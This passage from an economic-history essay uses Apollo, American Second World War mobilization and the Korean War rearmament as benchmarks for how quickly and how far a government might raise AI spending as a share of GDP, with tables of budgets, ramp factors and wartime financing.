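The Service's $3.0 billion for Apollo has the same gap, but it matters less. Dreier puts direct costs that year at $2.9 billion, or $3.3 billion with facilities, overhead and tracking stations. All three amounts round to 0.4% of GDP. The error is bigger for the programme's total cost, which the old table puts at $19.4 billion, three-quarters of Dreier's figure. The table lists no spending on the Saturn I rocket before fiscal 1964, although the rocket first flew in 1961.

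Adding up Apollo's annual shares of GDP for all fourteen years gives 3.4% of one year's GDP. That is close to the 3.6% that Cotra gives for four peak years, so her figure may describe the whole programme instead.

### How NASA could spend the money so quickly

It was easy to tell whether Apollo had succeeded, because its goal was to land an American on the Moon and bring him home before 1970. The Congressional Research Service also points out that the government was Apollo's only customer, so NASA, unlike the energy research programmes that followed the 1973 oil crisis, didn't have to build anything that private buyers would want. A state AI programme might have a single customer too, but it would probably struggle to find a goal as clear as a Moon landing, since researchers disagree about what would count as AGI.

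NASA also bought most of what it needed from existing companies. By fiscal 1962, 90% of its spending went to outside contractors. American Spacecraft's *Gearing Up for Project Apollo*, a copy of a NASA history, puts the contractors' workforce at 36,500 in 1960 and 376,700 in 1965, while NASA's own staff grew from 10,000 to 36,000 by 1966. Some contractors had spare capacity, including Boeing and McDonnell, which didn't want to lay off the engineers it had hired to design the F-4 Phantom fighter. In April 1962 Apollo also received the DX priority rating, which the US-China Commission later wanted for AI.

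NASA built Apollo's facilities early. It committed 83% of the programme's $1.8 billion construction budget by the end of fiscal 1964. Construction fell from more than a quarter of all Apollo money in fiscal 1962 and 1963 to less than 1% by fiscal 1966. The Moon rocket's Florida launch complex alone cost nearly $500 million, and NASA scheduled 90% of that for fiscal 1963 and 1964, according to Apollo Explorer's *Moonport*.

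Construction was only 7% of Apollo's total cost, whereas "plant" made up 73% of the Manhattan Project's. The categories don't match exactly, but the gap is too wide for that to matter much. Apollo mostly paid engineers and technicians to design, build and test rockets and spacecraft, so it is a weaker guide than the Manhattan Project to a data-centre programme.

Webb helped by asking for plenty of money at the start. The Strategist, a commentary site run by an Australian think tank, quotes an account in which NASA's estimators put Apollo's cost at about $7 billion in 1961. Managers raised the figure to between $10 billion and $12 billion, and within hours Webb changed it to $20 billion. Robert Seamans, then NASA's associate administrator, recalled, "We were aghast". If the account is right, Webb's guess was much closer than his experts' estimate, though Apollo still cost 29% more than he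 had allowed. The Manhattan Project could hide that it had overrun its early estimate by a factor of nine, but NASA would have had to explain an overrun to Congress.

### What a crash programme would have cost

In the autumn of 1962 Kennedy asked whether NASA could reach the Moon sooner. Webb replied that the existing plan, which aimed for a landing in late 1967, was "a vigorous and driving effort" but not a crash programme (NASA, 1962). An extra $427 million in fiscal 1963 might bring the landing forward by six months. Bringing it forward by a year would take about $1.7 billion more over two years and raise costs by a further 10–15% in the three years after that. Contractors would have to work double and triple shifts, and the schedule would leave no room for a significant test failure.

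NASA never got the extra money, and it probably wouldn't have helped much. According to the agency's later analysis, the holdup was the lunar module, which took astronauts down to the surface. It wasn't ready until the summer of 1969 because its designers had technical problems that more staff couldn't have solved. George Mueller, who took over human spaceflight in 1963, found that at the existing pace the first landing might not happen until 1971. He made up the time by cutting test flights. Apollo was already close to the point where more money would have increased spending without bringing the landing forward.

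### The budget fell before anyone landed

Webb worried from the start that the sense of crisis would pass, so he tried to tie Congress and the president to a long-term commitment, without much success. When he asked for $5.7 billion in March 1963, 54% more than the year before, NASA met its first significant resistance in Congress, according to Apollo Explorer's *Where No Man Has Gone Before*. A House committee cut $474 million from the request, Time's *Space Still Moonward Bound* reported, and NASA received $5.1 billion. Kennedy also had doubts. He suggested a joint mission with the Soviet Union, first to its leader, Khrushchev, ten days after announcing the goal, and again at the United Nations in September 1963.

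NASA's budget authority peaked in fiscal 1965 and fell in each of the next seven years. By fiscal 1969, which ended three weeks before the first landing, the agency's outlays were 28% below their peak and Apollo's obligations were 27% below theirs.

Some of this decline was normal. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* explains that the cost of a space project usually peaks well before the mission, because design and construction cost more than operations. But NASA's other projects didn't receive the savings, and their funding also fell. Subtracting Apollo's obligations from the agency's budget authority leaves about $2.05 billion for everything else in fiscal 1965 and $1.54 billion in fiscal 1969, a fall of 25%. This calculation is rough because it mixes two stages of the budget, but it suggests that support for the whole agency was weakening.

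NASA also had more competition for money. Between fiscal 1965 and 1968, military outlays rose from $49 billion to $80 billion as the Vietnam War escalated, and federal spending on health and human services nearly tripled to $13 billion. The Soviet threat in space had become less pressing too. By late 1962 the White House still had no solid evidence that the Soviet Union was trying to land anyone on the Moon.

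Kennedy's speech therefore led to about three years of rapid funding growth and then roughly three years of steady funding. I wouldn't treat this as a general rule for peacetime programmes, because it is only one case and Apollo's main return was prestige. A government that saw its AI spending produce military or commercial advantages each year might keep spending for longer. But Apollo offers little support for a plan that needs budgets to rise for ten years after a single shock.

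### Artemis: the same destination with much less money

NASA is now trying to return astronauts to the Moon under a programme called Artemis. It has moved more slowly than Apollo, even though Apollo showed that a landing is possible and NASA can now use commercial rockets and launch sites that didn't exist in 1961. The Moon became the centrepiece of American space policy in 2017, and *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo* (Dreier, 2026) gives 2028 as the planned landing date. That is eleven years, compared with eight for Apollo.

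Dreier puts Artemis spending at about $6 billion a year on average, compared with a peak of about $42 billion for Apollo, both adjusted for inflation. The gap is even wider as a share of GDP, since $6 billion is about 0.02% of the American economy in 2025. He projects that Artemis will have cost $105 billion by its first landing, whereas Apollo had cost $290 billion. Apollo also got its money early, when engineers had to solve the hardest problems, while Artemis received about the same amount each year.

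Money isn't the only difference between Apollo and Artemis, since the destination of NASA's human spaceflight programme had changed several times before 2017. But given Artemis, it is hard to argue that a state will move quickly just because it knows a technology can work. In Levin and Maas's terms, a Moon landing has been on the runway for more than half a century, and governments have mostly chosen not to sprint.

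### Using Apollo as a benchmark

Apollo supports a forecast that a peacetime government will raise a programme's budget from a few hundred million dollars a year to about 0.5% of GDP within three years of deciding to do so. It is weaker evidence that a larger programme could grow at the same rate, because Apollo's budget was still small when it grew tenfold. An AI programme that already cost 0.5% of GDP would need 5% of GDP to do the same.

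Apollo cost about $309 billion in 2025 dollars, but matching its share of GDP in each of its fourteen years would cost about $1 trillion in the American economy of 2025. The second figure is the better benchmark for total cost.

A country at peace could afford more than 0.4% or 0.8% of GDP, though these figures are often treated as the limit. Webb's plan for a landing in 1966 would have given NASA $7.0 billion in fiscal 1964, or 1.1% of GDP, and he told Kennedy that the agency was prepared to carry it out. In fiscal 1966, when NASA's outlays peaked, the government spent more than nine times as much on the military.

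## The Second World War: the upper limit of mobilization

At the height of the Second World War, the United States spent about 40% of its GDP on defence, roughly a hundred times the Manhattan Project's share. No other American government programme has come close. The war is therefore the upper limit for estimates of how much a state could spend on AI. But the United States began its build-up with millions of unemployed workers, and by the end the government was controlling the economy in ways that voters would be unlikely to accept in peacetime.

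### American defence spending from 1939 to 1945

There are two sets of official figures. The budget figures, from the U.S. Government Printing Office's *Outlays by Superfunction and Function*, are by fiscal year, while the national accounts, which statisticians use to calculate GDP, are by calendar year. For 1940 to 1944, the table uses the national accounts shares in *The economics of World War II* (1998), a comparison of the six main powers by the economic historian Mark Harrison.

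| Year | Budget outlays, fiscal year ($ billion) | Share of GDP, fiscal year | National accounts share, calendar year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | – | – | just under 2% |
| 1940 | 1.7 | 1.7% | 2% |
| 1941 | 6.4 | 5.6% | 11% |
| 1942 | 25.7 | 17.8% | 31% |
| 1943 | 66.7 | 37.0% | 42% |
| 1944 | 79.1 | 37.8% | 42% |
| 1945 | 83.0 | 37.5% | about 36% |

The budget series starts in 1940, so the 1939 figure comes from the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Government consumption expenditures and gross investment*, which puts defence spending at $1.667 billion, or just under 2% of GDP. Harrison gives 1%. The 1945 share of about 36% is an estimate. It equals spending by all levels of government, which the Bureau's *Shares of gross domestic product* puts at 42.3% of GDP, minus about 6 percentage points for non-defence spending, assumed to be the same as in 1943 and 1944.

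### Why the peak is 37% in some sources and over 40% in others

The difference between fiscal and calendar years explains the large gaps in 1941 and 1942, but almost none of the gap at the peak. Averaging fiscal 1944 and 1945 to approximate calendar 1944 gives 37.6%, still more than four percentage points below Harrison's 42%.

Most of the gap at the peak must therefore come from what each system counts as defence. The budget tables list transportation separately, and its outlays rose from $392 million in fiscal 1940 to $3.9 billion in fiscal 1944. If most of that increase was for wartime shipping, moving it to defence would add about 1.7 percentage points of GDP. The St. Louis Fed's *Which War Saw the Highest Defense Spending?* (2020) uses the wider national accounts definition, which puts defence above 40% of GDP in both 1943 and 1944.

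Revisions to GDP matter less. According to an older edition of the U.S. Government Printing Office's budget tables, the edition's own GDP figures were generally 2.5% to 4% too low. Correcting them would lower a 38% share by about 1 to 1.5 percentage points.

Some sources report shares well above 42% because they divide by a measure smaller than GDP. Harrison (1988), in *Resource mobilization for World War II*, used net national product, which excludes depreciation of buildings and machines, and valued it before sales taxes and similar charges. This made the American denominator more than a fifth smaller and raised the peak share to 54%. The share also depends on which year's prices are used. Harrison gives 39.9% for 1944 at 1939 prices, and his later chapter gives 45% at 1958 prices.

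The choice of output measure and the definition of military spending can reverse a comparison between countries. Historians long believed that Britain had mobilized far more of its economy than the United States, partly because Berenice Carroll compared a British figure of 64% with an American one of 42%. Harrison found that she had divided British spending by net product and American spending by gross product, and had counted some repayments of old British defence loans as military spending.

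As a share of GDP, the American peak was between 38% and 42%, depending on how widely one defines defence.

### How fast the share rose

The triggering shock can be either France's surrender to Germany in June 1940 or Japan's attack on Pearl Harbor in December 1941. The table uses the calendar-year shares because the United States was at peace for almost all of calendar 1941.

| Measure | From the fall of France, 1940 | From Pearl Harbor, 1941 |
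|---|---|---|
| Peak share (1944) | 42% | 42% |
| Share gain (percentage points) | 40 | 31 |
| Time to peak (years) | 4 | 3 |
| Ramp factor of the share | 2.1 | 1.6 |

As with Apollo, the time to peak makes the build-up look slower than it was. Defence spending had already reached 42% of GDP in 1943, and then grew only as fast as the economy. The rise to that level took three years from the fall of France (a ramp factor of 2.8) and two from Pearl Harbor (a ramp factor of 2.0).

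Nine points of the 40-point rise came before the United States entered the war. That understates how much had already changed, since defence spending added 11.3 percentage points to real GDP growth in 1941, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. The armed forces grew from under 500,000 people in 1940 to an average of 1.6 million in 1941.

Weapons production lagged behind spending. American factories made $4.5 billion of munitions in 1941 (in 1944 prices), three times as much as in 1940 but only about a tenth of the $42 billion they made in 1944. A country could therefore seem well mobilized, judging by its budget, while much of the money was still going into camps, machine tools and unfinished factories.

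Defence investment, which includes weapons and ships as well as buildings and equipment, resembles AI capex more closely than soldiers' pay does. According to the national accounts figures relayed by DBnomics' *National defense (line 3)*, it rose from $837 million in 1940 to $7.4 billion in 1941 and $38.1 billion in 1943, a little under a fifth of GDP. If AI capex ever approached that share, it would rival the largest investment effort in American history, though tanks and data centres are different kinds of assets.

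### Other countries went higher

Harrison's figures for the other powers show that a country could spend more than 42%. They give military spending as a percentage of national income, and the last column shows the largest rise in any two years.

| Country | 1939 | 1940 | 1941 | 1942 | 1943 | 1944 | Largest two-year rise (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1 | 2 | 11 | 31 | 42 | 42 | 31 (1941–43) |
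| Britain | 15 | 44 | 53 | 52 | 55 | 53 | 38 (1939–41) |
| Germany | 23 | 40 | 52 | 64 | 70 | about 75 | 29 (1939–41) |
| Japan | 22 | 22 | 27 | 33 | 43 | 76 | 43 (1942–44) |
| Soviet Union | – | 17 | 28 | 61 | 61 | 53 | 44 (1940–42) |
| Italy | 8 | 12 | 23 | 22 | 21 | – | 15 (1939–41) |

The Soviet figures use constant 1937 prices, and the others use current prices. The denominators also vary slightly, so a difference of two or three percentage points between countries means little.

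Britain's share rose 29 points between 1939 and 1940, almost as much as the United States' share rose in the two years after 1941. It then stayed between 52% and 55% for four years, which might indicate a sustainable limit. Harrison's 1988 article suggests that, for each soldier, Britain needed roughly one worker in the defence industries and two more making food, clothing and other necessities. If the army had taken many more people, soldiers would have lacked weapons or workers would have lacked necessities. Churchill capped the army at two million in March 1941 for this reason.

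Military spending in Germany and Japan reached about three-quarters of national income in 1944, and both economies then collapsed. The Soviet Union survived a share of 61%, though Harrison thinks it could not have sustained its 1942 effort from its own resources for more than a year. On this evidence, a large economy might sustain a share of about 50% for several years, but the countries with higher shares were depleting themselves.

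Foreign supplies also inflate several of these figures. Britain and the Soviet Union received American goods under Lend-Lease, the programme that supplied the Allies without immediate payment, and Germany took food, materials and money from the countries it occupied. At its peak, each of the three got about a sixth of its national income from abroad. When Harrison counted only what each economy supplied itself, as a share of net product, Britain's peak fell from 57% to 47%, below the American 54%, and Germany's fell from 76% to 60%. These lower figures are the better guide for AI budgets because a state that wanted to spend heavily on AI couldn't count on an ally to fund part of it.

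### What it cost civilians

One rough measure of the war's burden is how much real GDP each country had left after war spending. In the United States, this remainder was only about 4% smaller in 1944 than in 1939. Between 1939 and 1943, it fell by about a third in Britain and by 57% in Germany. It fell by nearly 70% in Japan between 1939 and 1944, and by almost 70% in the Soviet Union in just two years, from 1940 to 1942.

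The calculation leaves out foreign supplies, so it overstates the loss in Britain, Germany and the Soviet Union. Counting what Germany took from abroad reduces its loss from 57% to roughly a third. The Soviet Union had also lost land where more than 60 million people had lived before the war, so the loss per person was proportionally smaller than the total loss, though still catastrophic. The country had almost no unemployed workers or idle factories before the invasion, and then lost a large part of its economy, so whatever the army needed had to come out of civilian living standards that were already low.

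Britain started with some spare capacity and wasn't invaded. Its economy grew by about a quarter, which paid for just over half of the increase in war spending that Britain financed itself. The government covered the rest by rationing most consumer goods, directing people into war jobs and restricting investment. Britons had a lot less to buy, but food and power supplies never broke down.

The United States is the outlier. According to Harrison, household consumption rose throughout the war, and the government conscripted soldiers but never had to order workers into industrial jobs. The official consumption figures probably overstate how well off people felt, since they couldn't legally buy a new car or enough petrol for a long trip at any price. Even so, Americans had a much easier war than anyone else while their country put 42% of its output into fighting it.

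### Where the American resources came from

Multiplying Harrison's GDP estimates by his defence shares at constant prices shows how much of the war effort came from extra output and how much from cuts elsewhere. The figures are in billions of 1990 dollars.

| Year | Total output | War | Everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 869 | 9 | 860 |
| 1940 | 943 | 19 | 924 |
| 1941 | 1,094 | 120 | 974 |
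| 1942 | 1,235 | 395 | 840 |
| 1943 | 1,399 | 602 | 797 |
| 1944 | 1,499 | 675 | 824 |

Until 1941 the United States could increase war spending and non-war output together, and they rose by $111 billion and $114 billion respectively. Then unused capacity began to run out. Between 1941 and 1943, war spending rose by about $480 billion. Economic growth supplied 63% of that increase, and the other 37% came from cutting non-war output by 18%.

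From 1939 to 1944, extra output covered about 95% of the increase. Harrison's 1988 article gives a much lower share, two-thirds, partly because it uses net product and partly because it relies on an older estimate of wartime growth, 52% instead of the 72% implied by the table. The true share could be anywhere in that range, because growth in real output is hard to measure when an economy switches from making cars to making bombers.

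The split for 1941 to 1943 is more relevant to forecasts for a modern economy. The economy was still recovering from the Great Depression in 1939, so any measure that starts there includes a large one-off gain from putting people back to work. Even the later split may be too optimistic, since some slack remained in 1941.

The resources became available in roughly this order:

1. **Unemployed workers and idle plant.** The standard estimate puts unemployment at almost 15% of the labour force in 1940, or about 10% if people on government work-relief schemes count as employed. By 1944 it was little more than 1%. Factories that had been running below capacity could take orders without new buildings. Harrison notes that the United States had far more unused capacity in 1938 than any of the other major powers.

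2. **More people at work, for longer.** Women, teenagers and retired people took jobs, and the average week in manufacturing rose from about 38 hours in 1940 to about 45 in 1944. Between 1940 and 1943, the share of the working population in the armed forces or war industries rose from 9% to 35%.

3. **Converted and new factories.** The government stopped the production of civilian cars in February 1942, and the car companies switched to tanks, trucks and aircraft engines. It also paid for a great deal of new plant. *The Economics of America's World War II Mobilization* cites an estimate that federal investment raised the economy's productive capacity by as much as 50%. Conversion had its limits, and in 1942 officials fell out over how much the country could feasibly produce.

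4. **Less civilian investment and consumption.** In 1942 defence added 29 percentage points to real GDP growth, according to the U.S. Bureau of Economic Analysis. The whole economy grew by only 13% on Harrison's figures, so other spending must have fallen sharply. If household consumption kept rising, the cuts fell on house-building, business investment and civilian government. Federal outlays on education, training, employment and social services, for example, dropped from $2.0 billion in fiscal 1940 to $160 million in fiscal 1944.

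Imports helped the other powers greatly, but the United States was a net exporter throughout the war, sending abroad goods worth 6% of its national income in 1943 and 1944. Lend-Lease accounted for about 15% of its military spending. Adding the American, British and Soviet shares together therefore counts some of the same tanks twice, once in the American budget and again in the British or Soviet one.

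The first two sources would be much smaller for an AI surge in a country with low unemployment. The third is closer to what an AI programme would need, but it takes longer, and a car factory can't easily start making advanced chips. An AI surge would therefore have to draw mostly on the fourth source, which people notice.

### Paying for it

Taxes and loans determined who gave up resources for the war, and whether they did so through tax, saving or higher prices, but couldn't create more steel or labour. In 1942, American workers were earning far more than before, but the shops had less to sell them. If they had all tried to spend their wages, prices would have risen sharply.

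The government first took some of that money in tax. Before the war, most workers paid no federal income tax. The Revenue Act of 1942 lowered the income at which people had to start paying, and from July 1943 employers withheld the tax from wages. The number of Americans paying income tax rose from about 4 million in 1939 to more than 40 million by 1945. Withholding mattered as much as the rates, because it brought in the money within weeks instead of the following year.

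Tax revenue still fell well short of the cost. Federal debt held by the public rose from $43 billion in fiscal 1940 to $235 billion in fiscal 1945. The increase equals about 62% of all federal spending, military and civilian, from fiscal 1941 through 1945. Total federal debt, which includes debt held by government accounts, rose from 52% of GDP to 118%.

The Treasury sold many of its bonds directly to households, through payroll savings plans and national campaigns with film stars. A worker who paid $18.75 for a savings bond would get $25 back in ten years, and meanwhile wasn't spending that money on scarce goods. Banks, insurers and other companies bought most of the rest.

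Heavy borrowing normally pushes up interest rates, because lenders want a better return for holding so much of one borrower's debt. The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, prevented this by promising to buy as many government securities as necessary to keep yields from rising above 0.375% on three-month Treasury bills and about 2.5% on the longest bonds. This held down the Treasury's interest costs. Net interest payments fell from 2.1% of the debt held by the public in fiscal 1940 to 1.3% in fiscal 1945. Although the debt grew more than fivefold during the war, net interest rose only from 0.9% of GDP at the start to 1.4% at the end.

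When the Federal Reserve bought bonds, it put new money into the banks, which made inflation even more likely. So the government controlled prices directly. In April 1942 it ordered most shops not to charge more than they had in March, and it later tightened controls on wages and food.

A price ceiling on its own leads to empty shelves, since the first customers buy everything. The government therefore rationed goods such as tyres, petrol, sugar, coffee, meat and shoes. To buy them, a family needed ration coupons as well as money. Similarly, industrial controls divided scarce metals among approved programmes.

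None of this was ready when the war began. Harrison describes the huge increase in war production in the first year as almost entirely unregulated, with agencies competing against each other and against private firms for the same factories. The government took about eighteen months to build a coherent system of controls, and it didn't have one office overseeing the whole effort until May 1943. By then, defence had almost reached its peak share, so the controls did more to keep the economy stable at that level than to get it there.

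Most modern states already have a withholding tax, and their central banks could cap interest rates if they were willing to risk inflation. General price controls and rationing would be much harder to introduce, but a smaller surge in spending might not need them. In 1941 the United States spent 11% of GDP on defence without an income tax on most workers, general price controls or food rationing.

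### What depended on a war of survival

Countries have spent about 10% of national income on defence without being at war. The United States reached 11% in 1941 because the fall of France had frightened its government. In 1938 Britain spent 7% and Germany about a sixth. The Soviet Union, by its own figures, spent 17% in 1940, before it was fighting Germany, and its defence burden remained heavy for decades after the war. A range of 10% to 20% is therefore a reasonable ceiling for a state that expects a war but isn't yet fighting a major one. The top of that range comes from dictatorships, which could hold down consumption without voters' consent. These shares also cover a country's whole military effort, of which an AI programme would be only one part.

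The American rise from 11% to 42% depended on the war. Without it, Congress would hardly have closed the civilian car industry, sent more than 11 million people into uniform or extended income tax to tens of millions of workers in a single year. People also lent the government their savings at low interest partly because they wanted it to win. A president who asked for the same sacrifices to build data centres would have to persuade the public, without an attack on American soil to point to, that losing an AI race would be as bad as losing the war.

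But danger alone didn't produce a high share. Italy's never rose above 23%, even when the fighting reached its territory, because it couldn't import the coal, oil and materials its factories needed. Japan had the same problem and raised its share only at the end of the war. Harrison concludes that a country had to be able to keep its economy working under stress, which was easier if it was rich, large or well supplied by allies. A modern state cut off from foreign chips could likewise be willing to spend but have little to buy.

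The spare capacity the United States had in 1940 came from the Depression, not from the threat to its survival, and another war wouldn't bring it back. A fully employed economy that tried to match the American build-up would have to cut civilian use much earlier, as the Soviet Union did.

The willingness to spend also faded once the danger passed. American defence spending fell from 37.5% of GDP in fiscal 1945 to 5.5% in fiscal 1947 and 3.6% in fiscal 1948.

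## The Korean War rearmament: a fast surge without total war

The United States spent about 5% of its output on defence before North Korea invaded South Korea in June 1950, and about 14% in 1952 and 1953. As a share of the economy, the increase was roughly twenty times the size of the Manhattan Project, but the government never took over the economy as it had in the Second World War. Few Americans were unemployed when the surge began, so the country's position was closer to a rich state's today than to its own in 1940.

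### A strategy without a budget

In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, three years earlier than predicted, and the Communists were winning control of mainland China. In January 1950 President Truman ordered a review of American strategy. Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, led the drafting. His team's report reached Truman on April 7. It is known as NSC-68, after the National Security Council, the president's committee on foreign and military policy.

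The National Security Council's *NSC 68*, written by Nitze's team, concluded that the Soviet Union would be able to deliver a devastating surprise atomic attack within four or five years. Once it could, the American threat to answer an invasion of Western Europe with nuclear weapons would be a much weaker deterrent. The United States and its allies therefore needed much larger conventional forces, and quickly.

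*NSC-68* (Drew, 1994) reprints a 1993 lecture in which Nitze described the drafting, alongside the documents themselves. Two of the State Department's leading experts on the Soviet Union, George Kennan and Charles Bohlen, thought the drafts exaggerated Soviet ambitions to expand. The CIA also estimated that the Soviet army had 175 combat-capable divisions, but analysts later found that only a third were at full strength. The case for the surge therefore rested partly on an overestimate of the Soviet threat. The same could easily happen with AI, since outsiders struggle to judge how advanced a secret programme is.

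NSC-68 contained no budget figure. Nitze privately thought the build-up would cost about $40 billion a year for four or five years, three times the existing military budget. But Secretary of State Dean Acheson told him to leave the number out, because he wanted the government to settle its policy before arguing about the cost. A figure would have met immediate opposition. Secretary of Defense Louis Johnson had promised Truman a budget of $13 billion, and Nitze found that senior officers at first couldn't imagine an increase of more than $5 billion.

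Truman wanted to hold down defence spending and pay off wartime debt, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Blueprint for Cold War Defense*. Five days after receiving NSC-68, he sent it to the full Council and asked what programmes it involved and what they would cost.

Truman had already resisted two shocks. Press reports collected in Valerie Ramey's *Defense News Shocks, 1889* (2016), mostly from *Business Week*, show that he kept to a defence budget ceiling of $15 billion in December 1948, six months after the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. A year later, after the Soviet bomb test, he lowered the ceiling to about $13 billion. By May 1950 he had begun to give way, but only by allowing at least $350 million more for aircraft. Officials talked of a further rise of "a billion or two" and didn't expect cash spending to jump until 1952.

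A rival's breakthrough in AI would not necessarily trigger a surge in spending. The Soviet bomb was extremely alarming, but for ten months it led to a plan and almost no money. Sputnik had a similar effect on the lunar programme eight years later.

### The invasion changed the decision

North Korea attacked on June 25, 1950, and Truman committed American forces within a week. In July he asked Congress for an extra $10 billion for defence. The invasion made NSC-68's account of Soviet intentions much easier to believe, and opposition within the government to the cost faded.

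Officials finished their first estimate of that cost, NSC-68/1, on September 21. It put the whole programme, including foreign aid and civil defence, at $35.3 billion for fiscal 1951, rising to $63.4 billion by 1953. Truman approved NSC-68's conclusions nine days later but sent the estimates back for more work.

Then China entered the war, and in November its troops drove the American and allied forces back from the Chinese border. Officials decided they couldn't wait four years for the build-up. The National Security Council's *NSC 68/4* (1950), which Truman approved on December 14, moved the target date for the planned forces from 1954 to June 30, 1952. Truman declared a national emergency two days after approving it.

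The government could react this quickly partly because Nitze's team had finished the strategy eleven weeks before the invasion. Even so, officials took almost three months after the attack to produce their first cost estimates, and they were still revising them in December.

### Most of the money wasn't for Korea

The fighting in Korea made up only a small part of the increase in defence spending. A June 1953 *Business Week* report, one of those Ramey collected, put the cost of the fighting at around $5 billion a year. Total defence spending was then about $53 billion a year, compared with about $15 billion before the invasion. The fighting therefore accounted for less than a tenth of the total and about an eighth of the increase.

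That estimate dates from the last weeks of the war, when the front had barely moved for two years, and the share was probably higher during the retreats and offensives of 1950. But most of the money went to preparations for a possible war with the Soviet Union, including larger American forces, arms for allies and new factories. Officials never planned the build-up around Korea. They noted in NSC 68/1 that an end to the fighting would hardly change their estimates, and they based the force levels in NSC 68/4 on the assumption that the war would be over by the middle of 1951.

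This makes the Korean War rearmament a more useful benchmark than its name suggests. A state racing to build AI would also be preparing for a contest with a rival, and would spend mostly on capacity it hoped would give it an advantage later.

### From appropriations to spending

Budget plans grew at every stage from July 1950 to the following January.

| Date | Defence budget plan | Amount ($ billion) |
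|---|---|---|
| Early 1950 | Truman's ceiling | 13.5 |
| July 1950 | Extra request after the invasion | 10 |
| September 1950 | Further request in preparation | 10–15 |
| December 1950 | Budget for fiscal 1951 that Truman had endorsed by the end of the NSC-68 process | 48.2 |
| January 1951 | Military programme for fiscal 1952 | 60 |

The $48.2 billion figure comes from Drew, and the other figures, except the July request, come from the press reports. Within six months of the invasion, Truman had endorsed a fiscal 1951 budget more than three times his old ceiling. That fiscal year ended in June 1951.

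Spending rose much more slowly than appropriations. In January 1951 the administration expected the armed forces to spend only $21 billion that fiscal year, less than half of the new budget, because suppliers hadn't yet delivered most of what the military had ordered. Appropriations alone would have made the surge look nearly complete when most of the money was still unspent.

The best yearly figures for national security spending as a share of gross national product (GNP) come from *The Korean Expansion* (Hickman 1955), a study for the National Bureau of Economic Research. For the United States, GNP is almost the same as GDP. Multiplying these shares by the GNP figures in *Government Expenditures and Government Controls* (Hickman 1955) gives the approximate spending in dollars.

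| Calendar year | Share of GNP | Spending ($ billion) | Federal surplus or deficit ($ billion) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950 | 6.4% | 18 | +9.6 |
| 1951 | 11.3% | 37 | +7.5 |
| 1952 | 14.1% | 49 | −2.4 |
| 1953 | 14.1% | – | – |

The 1950 share includes six months of war, so a better starting point is Truman's ceiling of $13.5 billion, which equalled 5.1% of GNP in the twelve months before the invasion. The ceiling leaves out some foreign military aid and other security spending that Hickman may have counted.

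Total government spending started to climb only at the end of 1950. Between July and September, it was no higher than in the previous quarter, after seasonal adjustment. By the second quarter of 1951 it was 28% higher than a year earlier, and it rose another 22% over the next twelve months. These totals include state and local government, so the military increase was much steeper.

The peak year is 1953, since the share was the same as in 1952 but the economy was larger.

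| Measure, from the invasion | Starting from 1950 as a whole | Starting from the pre-war budget |
|---|---|---|
| Peak share (1953) | 14.1% | 14.1% |
| Share gain (percentage points) | 7.7 | about 9 |
| Time to peak (years) | 3 | 3 |
| Ramp factor of the share | 1.3 | 1.4 |

The share already reached its peak level in 1952, so the climb took two years, with a ramp factor of 1.5 from calendar 1950. In the first of those years the share grew by a factor of almost 1.8. The Manhattan Project, with a ramp factor of 2.7, and Apollo in its early years grew faster, but both started from a tiny base. The rearmament added 4.9 percentage points of GNP in 1951 alone, more than ten times what either programme cost at its peak.

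### How quickly people changed their forecasts

Spending data record when the government paid its bills, but people react as soon as they expect the money. *Identifying Government Spending Shocks* (Ramey, 2011) shows that standard statistical methods treat a rise in military spending as a surprise when it appears in the accounts, even though forecasters have often predicted it. This timing error can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect on consumption.

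Ramey therefore built a series of changes in expected spending. She collected forecasts of defence budgets from the press, averaged those made in each quarter and subtracted the previous quarter's average. She then converted the differences for future years into a single present value, using the interest rate on government bonds. The table gives some of the forecasts behind her Korean War figures, in billions of dollars. They include aid to allies.

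| Date of forecast | Fiscal 1951 | Fiscal 1952 | Fiscal 1953 | Fiscal 1954 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the invasion | 15 | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Mid-July 1950 | 27.5 | 27.5 | 27.5 | – |
| Early August 1950 | 33 | 33 | 33 | 27 |
| September 1950 | 25.5 | 48 | 50 | 50 |
| December 1950 | 26 | 52 | 60 | 60 |
| January 1951 | 27 | 53 | 60 | 55 |

Within three weeks of the invasion, forecasters had nearly doubled their figure for the next year's budget. By the end of September, when the government had hardly increased its spending, they had more than tripled their forecast for fiscal 1952. Meanwhile, their forecast for fiscal 1951 fell from $33 billion to about $26 billion as they realized how long it would take to spend the money.

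Ramey puts the present value of the change in expected defense spending at $179.4 billion in the third quarter of 1950 and another $124 billion in the fourth, after China intervened. The total exceeds American GNP for 1950, about $287 billion. In the first quarter of 1951 the change was only $4.1 billion. People had formed their view of the rearmament within about six months, and most later revisions were small cuts.

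These present values depend heavily on her assumption that people expected the higher spending to last until fiscal 1960. She based it on press reports that quoted officials guessing "maybe for a decade, maybe a generation", but she acknowledges that the forecasts conflicted and that she had to make many judgement calls. About two-thirds of the $179.4 billion comes from the years after fiscal 1953, so the yearly forecasts are firmer evidence than the totals.

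Forecasters correctly predicted that defence spending would rise, but they overestimated the peak. In December 1950, and again in July 1951, *Business Week* expected defence to take about 20% of the economy at the height of the build-up. It never took much more than 14%. The expected date of the peak also slipped from mid-1952 to late 1953, as deliveries fell behind and the government stretched out the programme. This record suggests that if a government announced a huge AI budget, early forecasters would get the scale roughly right within months but expect the money to arrive too soon.

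Political enthusiasm for rearmament faded faster than the spending, because contracts signed during the initial alarm kept outlays high long afterward. By March 1951, four months after China's intervention, the press was reporting a "letdown" in Washington and threats by Congress to approve less money than Truman wanted. In April 1952 the House of Representatives cut $4.7 billion from the military budget.

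### Prices rose before the spending did

The worst inflation of the Korean War came in its first nine months. Hickman shows that the timing doesn't fit the military budget as the cause. Government spending was flat in the third quarter of 1950, and the public finances were in surplus.

Households and businesses caused the inflation by buying early. Americans remembered the shortages of the last war, and many rushed to buy durable goods in the summer of 1950. Businesses built up stocks for the same reason. Prices steadied in October and November, then jumped when the Chinese offensive set off a second wave of buying. Some sellers probably also raised prices because they expected a freeze. Wholesale prices peaked in the first quarter of 1951, well before the defence build-up did.

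The economy had little room to absorb the extra demand. Unemployment was 5% when the war began and 3% by early 1951.

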